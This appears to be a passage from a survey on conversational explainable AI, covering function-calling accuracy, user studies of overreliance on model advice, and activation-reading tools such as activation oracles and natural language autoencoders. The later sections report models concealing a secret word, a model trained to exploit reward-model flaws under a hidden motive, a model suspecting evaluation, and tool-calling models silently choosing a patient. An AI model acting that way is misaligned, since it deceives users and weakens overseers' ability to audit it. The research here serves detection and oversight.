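A language model that never receives the results of its calls also cannot use an odd result to detect a wrong call. Barbu and colleagues therefore tested how often six models make the right call. They wrote a small set of test cases by hand, then generated more with a language model that was not one of the six and reviewed and corrected its output. The final set has 343 turns. A turn counts as correct only if the model calls exactly the right functions with the right arguments, or calls nothing when no function fits.

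Overall, the six models got between 72% and 90% of the turns right. The table shows the results by type of turn for Gemma 4 MoE, the best model overall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ran the assistant in the user study. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among all six models.

| Type of turn | Turns | Gemma 4 MoE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
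| Direct question | 98 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Detail carried over from an earlier turn | 38 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.61–0.95 |
| Change or correction of the patient or item discussed | 38 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Missing detail | 34 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Unusual wording | 33 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Several functions needed | 25 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Request that no function supports | 25 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64–0.92 |
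| No function needed | 23 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Request that conflicts with the context | 15 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.13–0.87 |
| Irrelevant context | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

The models differ most when a request conflicts with the earlier conversation and the right response is a clarifying question. Gemma 4 MoE handled 13 of these 15 turns correctly and Gemini only 2, because Gemini nearly always guessed and called a function. Guessing helps when the earlier conversation makes the user's meaning clear, and Gemini was much better at carrying details over. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

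Some wrong function calls are hard to notice. When a question did not specify a patient, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. The doctor would then see a correct explanation of the wrong patient's prediction, and the only sign of the error would be the patient number in the function call on the screen.

Other mistakes came from overly helpful responses. When asked about treatment, prognosis or referral, which the heart disease model does not cover, some language models ran a series of explanation functions on the patient. Kimi K2.5 once invented a function that did not exist. Some language models listed everything the system can do instead of asking for the missing detail.

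Small error rates compound over a conversation. If Gemma 4 MoE gets 89.8% of turns right and its errors are independent, the chance of five correct turns in a row is 0.898⁵, or about 58%. That chance also depends on the types of turn. If a user asks one direct question and then four follow-ups that each depend on an earlier detail, the scores in the table imply that Gemma 4 MoE has about a 24% chance of getting all five right and Gemini about 76%, although Gemma has the higher overall score.

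These figures are rough. Errors in a real conversation probably aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can cause the next. The test also contains more awkward requests than most users would make, and users can correct errors they notice.

### How long an answer takes

Gemma 4 MoE had a median response time of 2.0 seconds. Nine out of ten of its responses arrived within 4.0 seconds, and the slowest took 32.7 seconds. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a median of 3.5 seconds, but one in ten of its responses took more than 12.2 seconds, and the slowest took 134.2 seconds. Gemma's median meets Robert Miller's two-second limit for conversation, but its slowest response far exceeds it.

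Running the explanation method adds negligible time for the small heart disease model, but estimating Shapley values by sampling can add several seconds for a deep network.

The user also has to think of a question, type it and read the reply. TalkToModel usually replied in under two seconds, but its users took a median of 76 seconds to answer each study question. A doctor reviewing a patient's file has that much time, but a doctor performing a colonoscopy would have to let go of the instruments to type even one question. A driver could not use such a system while the car is manoeuvring.

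### The comparison with a dashboard

Barbu and colleagues compared the assistant with explainerdashboard, the tool that Slack and colleagues had used. Both interfaces gave access to the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Ten people with backgrounds in healthcare took part online without supervision. The researchers excluded five because their answers suggested that they had used AI or otherwise taken part dishonestly to get the payment. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy.

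| Task | Assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a patient's prediction | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Find the effect of changing one feature | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Name the feature that contributed most to a patient's prediction | 4 of 5 correct | 0 of 5 correct |
| Describe the model (assistant) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 gave a substantive description |
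| Find a change that alters the prediction | 5 of 5 gave a substantive answer | 4 of 5 gave a substantive answer |

The largest difference was in identifying the most important feature. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients instead of the one that mattered most for the patient in question. The dashboard shows both rankings side by side, and two participants wrote that they were unsure which to use. The assistant showed only the scores for the patient they had asked about. Slack and colleagues found the same weakness in the same dashboard with many more people, which makes this result more credible.

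The assistant caused a different confusion in one participant, who was asked to describe the model that makes the predictions and answered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that runs the chat. Someone who makes this mistake might trust a prediction because the chat is fluent, or distrust it because chatbots make things up, but neither reason applies to the heart disease model.

Participants typically rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and how well they understood the system. Their typical ratings for trust and likely future use were the same for both tools. In follow-up interviews, all three interviewees wanted a tool that combines the two. One suggested adding the chat to the dashboard, and another adding charts to the chat. The three energy specialists in the earlier study by Krjutškov and colleagues had clearly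 preferred the chat, although they were nearly as accurate with the dashboard, getting 14 of 15 answers right compared with 15 of 15 with the assistant.

A study of five people can reveal problems that designers had not thought of, such as mistaking the chat model for the medical model, but not how common they are. The difference of four correct answers to none is weak evidence by itself, because if the interfaces were equally good, all four differences would still have a one-in-eight chance of pointing the same way. The two interfaces also came with questions about different patients. Barbu and colleagues therefore treat the study as exploratory and draw no statistical conclusions.

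Also, the heart disease model was a single decision tree, not a deep network. The tree checks at most four yes-or-no conditions about a patient, so anyone could read the exact reason for a prediction from it. The experiment shows how people get explanations from two interfaces, but explanations of a deep network would be much harder to compute and check.

### When the answer is right and the user's conclusion is wrong

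In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people conclude from an explanation. Their model was a small three-layer neural network that used six features to score applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning.

The participants read the explanations correctly when these contained the answer. When an explanation did not contain it, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for finding it. For example, four of the nine thought a negative feature score showed which way the applicant should change that feature, but such a score cannot show this. When shown curves of how the prediction changes with each feature, all nine tried to work out from the curves' shapes which feature had mattered most.

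Xuan and colleagues then gave the participants a chat system that answered each question with a suitable explanation, but the misreadings often persisted. One person read the correct feature scores and still believed that the features in a counterfactual explanation must be the most important ones. A system can therefore parse a question correctly and run the right method without correcting the mistaken belief behind it.

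Xuan and colleagues' solution, the Explanation Navigator, first checks whether the user's question can be answered from the displayed explanation. If not, it tells the user why and shows one that can be used to answer it. To test the system, they divided 316 people into groups that saw either feature scores or curves, with no chat, a chat that only pointed out the explanation's limits, or the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chat. For six of the questions, the correct response was that the question could not be answered from the explanation.

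| Share of these questions answered correctly | Feature scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The participants also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". Both chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without chat. Extra practice may therefore account for part of their advantage, but it cannot explain much of the difference between the two kinds of chat, which took about the same time. The large study had no group with an ordinary chat system, so only the nine interviews offer a comparison with such systems.

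In the two chat groups, 77.5% of the questions people typed couldn't be answered from the explanation on their screen. Participants had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which may have led them to ask about more than they would have on their own.

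## The loan approval experiment and what conversation did to decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do when the model is wrong. The studies of TalkToModel, SimXAI and the Explanation Navigator did not, nor did the five-person clinical study by Barbu and colleagues. In the experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applications with advice from a model. People who could discuss that advice freely with a language model abandoned their own correct answers far more often than people who saw the advice without any explanation.

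### Ten applications, two decisions each

Each application listed 11 facts about the applicant, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. At both stages, they named the three facts that had influenced them most.

The researchers picked the ten cases so that the model was right on seven. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice were right about 60% of the time, so the model was more accurate than a typical participant. But it rejected two creditworthy applicants and approved one who was not creditworthy, and it was highly confident in two of these three cases.

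Five groups of 61 or 62 people saw the model's verdict but had different access to explanations. The control group saw only the verdict. The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation in tabs, including Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and what-if tests. The scripted-chat group got the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus. The evaluative-chat group used a version of the script that repeatedly compared the three facts the person had named with the model's reasons. The last group could type anything to an agent based on GPT-4, which chose the explanation methods and put the results into words. Chat users had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each application.

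The model was a gradient boosted tree, as in the TalkToModel study, and not a deep network.

### What the measures count

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which people rely on advice appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people are doing this.

Suppose a participant starts out right on six of the ten applications, and the model is right on seven. She is right on four of those seven and on two of the three that the model gets wrong, so she disagrees with the model on five applications. Of those five, she first got three wrong and two right. After seeing the model's advice, she corrects two of the three wrong answers but gives up one of the two right ones, so she ends with seven right answers. A second participant with the same first answers adopts the model's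 answer every time and also ends with seven.

He and colleagues distinguish these two people with two measures that count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Relative positive AI reliance is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct after receiving correct advice. It is 2/3 for the first participant and 3/3 for the second. Relative positive self-reliance is the share of a person's correct answers that they keep after receiving wrong advice. It is 1/2 for the first participant and 0/2 for the second. A low score on this second measure is overreliance in a strict sense, because the person gave up a correct answer.

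### What the five groups did

The table gives the averages for each group. Agreement is the share of final decisions that matched the model's verdict.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement | Own mistakes corrected | Correct answers kept | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
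| Evaluative chat | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the model significantly more than the control group and kept significantly fewer correct answers. The agent group also kept significantly fewer than the dashboard group. The evidence for a benefit is weaker. Only the scripted-chat group corrected significantly more of its mistakes than the control group, and the overall test for that measure missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were testing four hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all five averaged below the 70% they would have reached by always following the model.

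These averages also imply how well people told good advice from bad. Let r be the share of right advice that a group followed and w the share of wrong advice. With seven right verdicts and three wrong ones,

agreement = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the agent group, this is (0.89 − 0.63 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 93%. The same calculation for every group gives these figures, which rounding in the published averages could shift by up to two points:

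| Group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chat | 90% | 87% |
| Evaluative chat | 85% | 85% |
| Language-model agent | 87% | 93% |

Even the control group followed most of the wrong advice, partly because some people had made the same mistakes on their own. But it followed right advice somewhat more often than wrong advice. That difference nearly disappeared among people who used the dashboard or the scripted chats, and people who used the agent followed wrong advice more often than right advice.

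*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern. Its AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Adding separate advice for each type of input, together with explanations in words, raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. Decisions improved because people followed the AI more often, which helps when it is usually right, but they did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

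The loan experiment has two weaknesses. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts, so the figures for how often people kept their correct answers depend on how misleading three particular applications were. He and colleagues added the agent as a follow-up to their registered plan and recruited its group separately, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Such differences between groups are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.57 to 0.11, especially since the three other groups given explanations also show a large fall. The accuracy result is less certain, because with about 61 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more and could easily have missed a real gain of three or four.

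An apparent replication should not count as independent evidence. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, report the same pattern among 57 people who checked security alerts from drones. But on four of their five measures of behavior, the averages, spreads and test statistics match those for the control, dashboard and agent groups in the loan experiment to the last published digit. Such a match would be extraordinary with different people and a different task.

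### What people understood

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that the conversational interface can improve users' understanding of the model and their trust in it, but their tests did not support the claim about understanding. The dashboard group and the two scripted chat groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model. On one of three trust scales, all three groups scored higher than the control group, but the chat groups did not score significantly higher than the dashboard group.

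The researchers also used an objective measure, comparing the three facts that participants named as their reasons with the model's ranking of the facts by Shapley value. Participants who named the model's top three got full marks. The agent group scored significantly lower than the other three groups with explanations, even though its members had looked at Shapley values significantly more often than the scripted-chat groups had.

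This measure is a doubtful test of understanding because it shows how closely people shared the model's priorities. A participant who realized that the model gave too much weight to credit history, and so relied on income instead, would score badly. It would be more direct to have participants predict the model's decisions on new applications, or pick the best of several models from their explanations, as in *Conversational Explanations* (2025).

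### The bike-rental experiment

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, studied how people learn where a model goes wrong, a problem for anyone supervising one. Their 42 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from facts such as temperature, wind speed and time of day. They could see a model's prediction and charts of how each fact affected it. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on only part of the data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

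One group could ask questions of a language model that had access to the bike-rental model, while the other could consult a fixed page of questions and answers. In a practice phase, participants made 16 predictions and saw the true figure after each. The bike-rental model did badly on half of these cases. Participants then made predictions for similar cases without the help or feedback, with a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy.

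| Measure | Chat | Fixed page |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences is significant. Both groups did better than guessing, which would give 20% on the first set of questions and 17% on the second. Overall, participants had an average error of 99.3, against 120.6 for the model on the same cases, whereas the loan participants did worse than their model. But everyone in the cycling experiment had some form of help, so the results cannot show whether the help contributed anything. People may have improved on the model because of the feedback or because they already knew that strong wind puts cyclists off.

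Kruschel and colleagues do not have enough data to support their statement that they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. Their published figures imply a 95% range for the chat's effect, compared with the fixed page, that runs from reducing the error by about 10 rentals to increasing it by about 15. For comparison, the participants' total advantage over the model was about 21 rentals.

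Participants also made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The experiment therefore tests the effect of offering people a chat, which may be smaller than the effect of using one. Participants no longer had the help when they made the predictions that counted, so their scores reflect what they had learned from it. An operator who could keep asking questions might do better. The researchers plan a larger study that will include a group without help and analyze how much people use the chat.

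### Is an illusion of understanding to blame?

He and colleagues suspect that the loan participants suffered from an illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People believe they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail, and then they become much less confident. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues with a similar result for AI. After seeing explanations, people felt they understood a model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. On this account, the explanations in the loan experiment made people feel able to judge the model's advice, and the agent's fluent answers strengthened that feeling.

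Participants who felt they understood the influential facts better tended to keep fewer of their correct answers (a correlation of −0.29), which fits the idea that feeling they understood the model led people to follow it. But they filled in the questionnaire after all ten decisions, so people who had gone along with the model may simply have concluded that it made sense.

Other results are harder to reconcile with an illusion. Participants whose reasons matched the model's ranking more closely kept fewer correct answers (−0.30), although they were more accurate overall. If that match reflects real understanding, it did not help them keep correct answers. The agent group, which should have had the strongest illusion, tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, and its confidence in its decisions was not significantly higher. The researchers never asked participants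 to explain the model and then rate their understanding again, which would have tested the illusion directly.

Explanations might instead make a system look more capable, whether or not people feel they understand it. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with systems that answered questions about pictures but were weak on colour. People who saw explanations rated all the systems' abilities higher, even though the answers were wrong. The researchers had expected the explanations to reveal the weakness. But the loan experiment offers little support for this account, because ratings of the model's reliability and competence did not differ significantly between groups.

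Another possibility is that some people treated the agent as a second adviser. They sent it 1,946 messages, about three for each application. About 40% were based on questions that the interface suggested, but some asked for its opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" If the agent then repeats the model's prediction, the person may feel outvoted, although both opinions come from the same source. He and colleagues did not report how often this happened. Tiredness may also have contributed, since this group spent more than an hour on a task that should have taken 30 minutes.

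### Explanations that people can check

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) examines this with mazes. An AI names an exit and explains its choice either by drawing the path on the maze or by listing the turns in words. Both explanations describe the same route, but it is much easier to see whether a drawn path runs through a wall than to follow a list of turns. The experiments showed that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the answer easy to check.

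The loan participants had little reason to check the model's decisions. A correct decision earned them five pence, about 22 seconds' pay at the study's intended wage of £8 an hour. The explanations also couldn't show them whether the model was right. A path drawn through a maze shows whether the exit is correct, but a high score for credit history shows only why the model rejected an applicant, not whether that applicant would have repaid the loan.

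People were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they could look at the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, with up to five minutes for each. An AI judged whether each claim was true and was wrong half the time. Participants could open the two documents the AI had based its judgment on, then either use the judgment or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct judgments and 36% of the wrong ones.

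This result is not directly comparable with the loan experiment, because asking for more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer. All participants also had access to the documents, so the experiment did not measure the documents' effect. Some participants saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and others saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. These differences had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

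The explanations led people to read less. Of the participants without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment. It might if an explanation misrepresented the documents, although some participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents had helped them find errors in the AI's reasoning.

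Like the fact-checkers, a doctor performing a colonoscopy can check an explanation against the evidence. If the explanation points to a visible feature of the polyp's surface, the doctor can look for it on the screen. The loan officer has no such evidence to check, because no one yet knows whether the applicant will repay the loan.

### Making people think first

Some researchers try to reduce overreliance with cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that these prompts reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and the prompts mainly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard.

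The loan experiment already included a common prompt of this kind, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. People still dropped correct answers, perhaps because they could do so without giving a reason. A stronger prompt asks people to consider why the advice might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that this works better than ordinary explanations, but also that people often find the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome. These prompts also take time, so they would suit a loan officer better than a driver.

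Another remedy, called evaluative AI, is to withhold the recommendation and show evidence for and against each possible answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts this with systems that lead with a recommendation and systems that give only an explanation. The evaluative chat in the loan experiment used part of this approach by starting from people's own reasons, but it still showed them the recommendation. Its users did not differ significantly from users of the ordinary scripted chat in trust or appropriate reliance. Adding feedback on people's reasons to a recommendation seems to achieve little, but withholding the recommendation might still help.

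Asking a follow-up question may not have the same effect as these prompts, even when the person has begun to doubt the answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. Heavy overreliers sometimes hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the error. People who relied on the chatbot less tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked its answer. These are correlations, so careful reading may be a sign of a careful person rather than a habit that would help everyone.

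Who asks the questions may matter. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make users reason about an answer helped them recognize flawed claims. It also cites a finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask their own follow-up questions. Xuan and colleagues' guided chat helped people read explanations correctly, but its users did not have to decide whether to follow the model.

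### The average effect of explanations

Few papers on explanation methods test them with people. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, still found 33 suitable studies for a meta-analysis, which averages the results of separate experiments. All 33 measured how often people made the right decision in a classification task.

Haag expresses each effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. In the loan experiment, that spread was about 11 percentage points of accuracy, so an effect of 0.1 would mean a difference of about one percentage point.

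AI advice with an explanation improved decisions by 0.52 compared with no help, or about six points on the loan experiment's scale. Compared with the same kind of advice without an explanation, it improved them by only 0.09, or about one point (95% range 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice itself. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found a similarly small, non-significant effect of adding explanations.

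Even 0.09 may be too high, because the added effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The average added effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences could be due to chance.

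Individual results varied, but much of the variation came from five unusual ones. Without them, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results were largely consistent. Large benefits in many settings therefore seem unlikely, at least for the kinds of task Haag included. The analysis left out numerical predictions, such as bike rentals, and studies that showed people explanations only after they had made a decision, to help them learn for the next one.

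A small average effect on accuracy can also result from larger effects that cancel out. In the loan experiment, people with explanations corrected more of their own mistakes on average but gave up more of their correct answers, and their accuracy hardly changed.

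## Tools that put a model's internal states into words

The explanations in the loan experiment described how facts about an applicant affected a prediction. Some newer tools, called activation verbalizers, instead describe a language model's internal state in ordinary sentences. They are language models trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. An operator can read their output without the hours of analysis that an attribution graph takes, and a sentence can convey more than a probe's single number. But a language model writes equally fluent sentences whether or not they are true, so their usefulness depends largely on whether anyone can check them.

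### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that answer free-form questions about activations. A program runs the model under study, called the target, on a text and copies some of its activations. It then gives the oracle, a copy of the same model with extra training, a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are placeholders, one for each copied activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

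new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the copied one, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable strength. The oracle then writes its answer, and the user can ask another question about the same activations.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third and largest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the copied activations. This task needs no labels, so it works with any text.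 Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours of processor time.

In the main tests, oracles had to report information that was missing from the text. In one, 20 target models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the targets had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and the prompt contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models got about 14% of these facts right, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35% right.

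These results show that oracles can extract some information that isn't in the prompt, but an operator could not rely on their answers. The open target models gave the right fact more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is mainly of interest when the target might conceal information. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses. It was not trained to express doubt, and its wrong answers look like its right ones.

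### From an activation to text and back

An oracle learns from questions with known answers, but researchers seldom know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two halves, both adapted from the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction ĥ:

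loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to closer reconstructions.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and early versions trained without a warm-up phase produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's wording from drifting too far. The readable English therefore comes partly from Claude's guesses about what another model might be thinking.

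The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A system that ignored its input and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15. The fraction explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The system scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

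The formula compares lists of numbers, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. Because the formula squares the errors, a reconstruction that scores 0.7 is typically still about 55% as far from the original as the average guess.

### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break, before the model had begun the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

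The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's real activation at the line break. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

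Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context, so a second experiment is more informative. The model's instructions showed a reward for even numbers, but a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit therefore changed the choice through its meaning, not by supplying the answer. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the set-up, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

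### Finding the cause of strange behavior

The most convincing use of the method was to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language the model later used and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

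This suggested that the model had wrongly inferred the user's native language. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. To discover this with an oracle, a person would have had to think to ask whether the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker.

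In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph, the slower method described earlier, supported this account.

The audit was a harder test. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes. The model had learned of these flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI agent had to discover the single motive behind the odd behavior. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions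 but no access to the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

That is a large relative gain, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer used for training. Descriptions from systems trained on a later layer included particular quirks but not the motive that connected them. When the agent could search the documents containing the invented study, the search alone worked well and adding the descriptions did not help.

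### False details on the right theme

The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are false statements presented in the same way as the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text the target model was reading. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even though the reconstructions improved.

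Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and give little weight to any single detail.

They also found that claims in the description of a text's last token were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of the tokens just before it. This check is useful, but it requires several descriptions instead of one, and a false claim could also recur if the model's misunderstanding persists.

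The second sign comes from the reconstructor. Deleting a claim that matches the activation should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. For individual texts, the pattern was so noisy that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

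All these checks concern claims about the text, which an operator can verify by reading it. The operator needs the tool for claims about the model's reasoning, and nobody knows how often those are false.

### The cost of describing an answer

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer takes 500,000 tokens. If the verbalizer writes 50 tokens a second, one description takes 10 seconds and all 1,000 take almost three hours, compared with 20 seconds for the answer. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

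An operator could have only a few tokens described instead, but would have to choose the right ones. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each long response and found fewer signs of this suspicion in the descriptions than in what the model wrote. Even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

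Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the computation needed for a smaller model. They capped descriptions at 150 tokens and trained a version that describes the average of several neighbouring activations. With averages over 16 tokens, a 1,000-token answer needs 63 descriptions, or about 9,500 tokens. Averaging works for information that persists across tokens, such as the model's awareness that it is inventing a record. It weakens information that appears at only one or two tokens, and an operator does not know in advance which kind matters.

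Oracles need much less compute, since a yes-or-no answer takes only one token. But the question can skew their answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbalizer further to answer questions, simple rewording shifted its scores by up to 10 points. It also gave confident but made-up reasons that fitted the question. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer, because the model can use the question to guess. Answers to follow-up questions are therefore weaker evidence.

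### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the reconstruction score itself. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second claim explains what the model is doing, but the reconstructor may need only the first to find the right activation. Someone could then replace the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not they were true.

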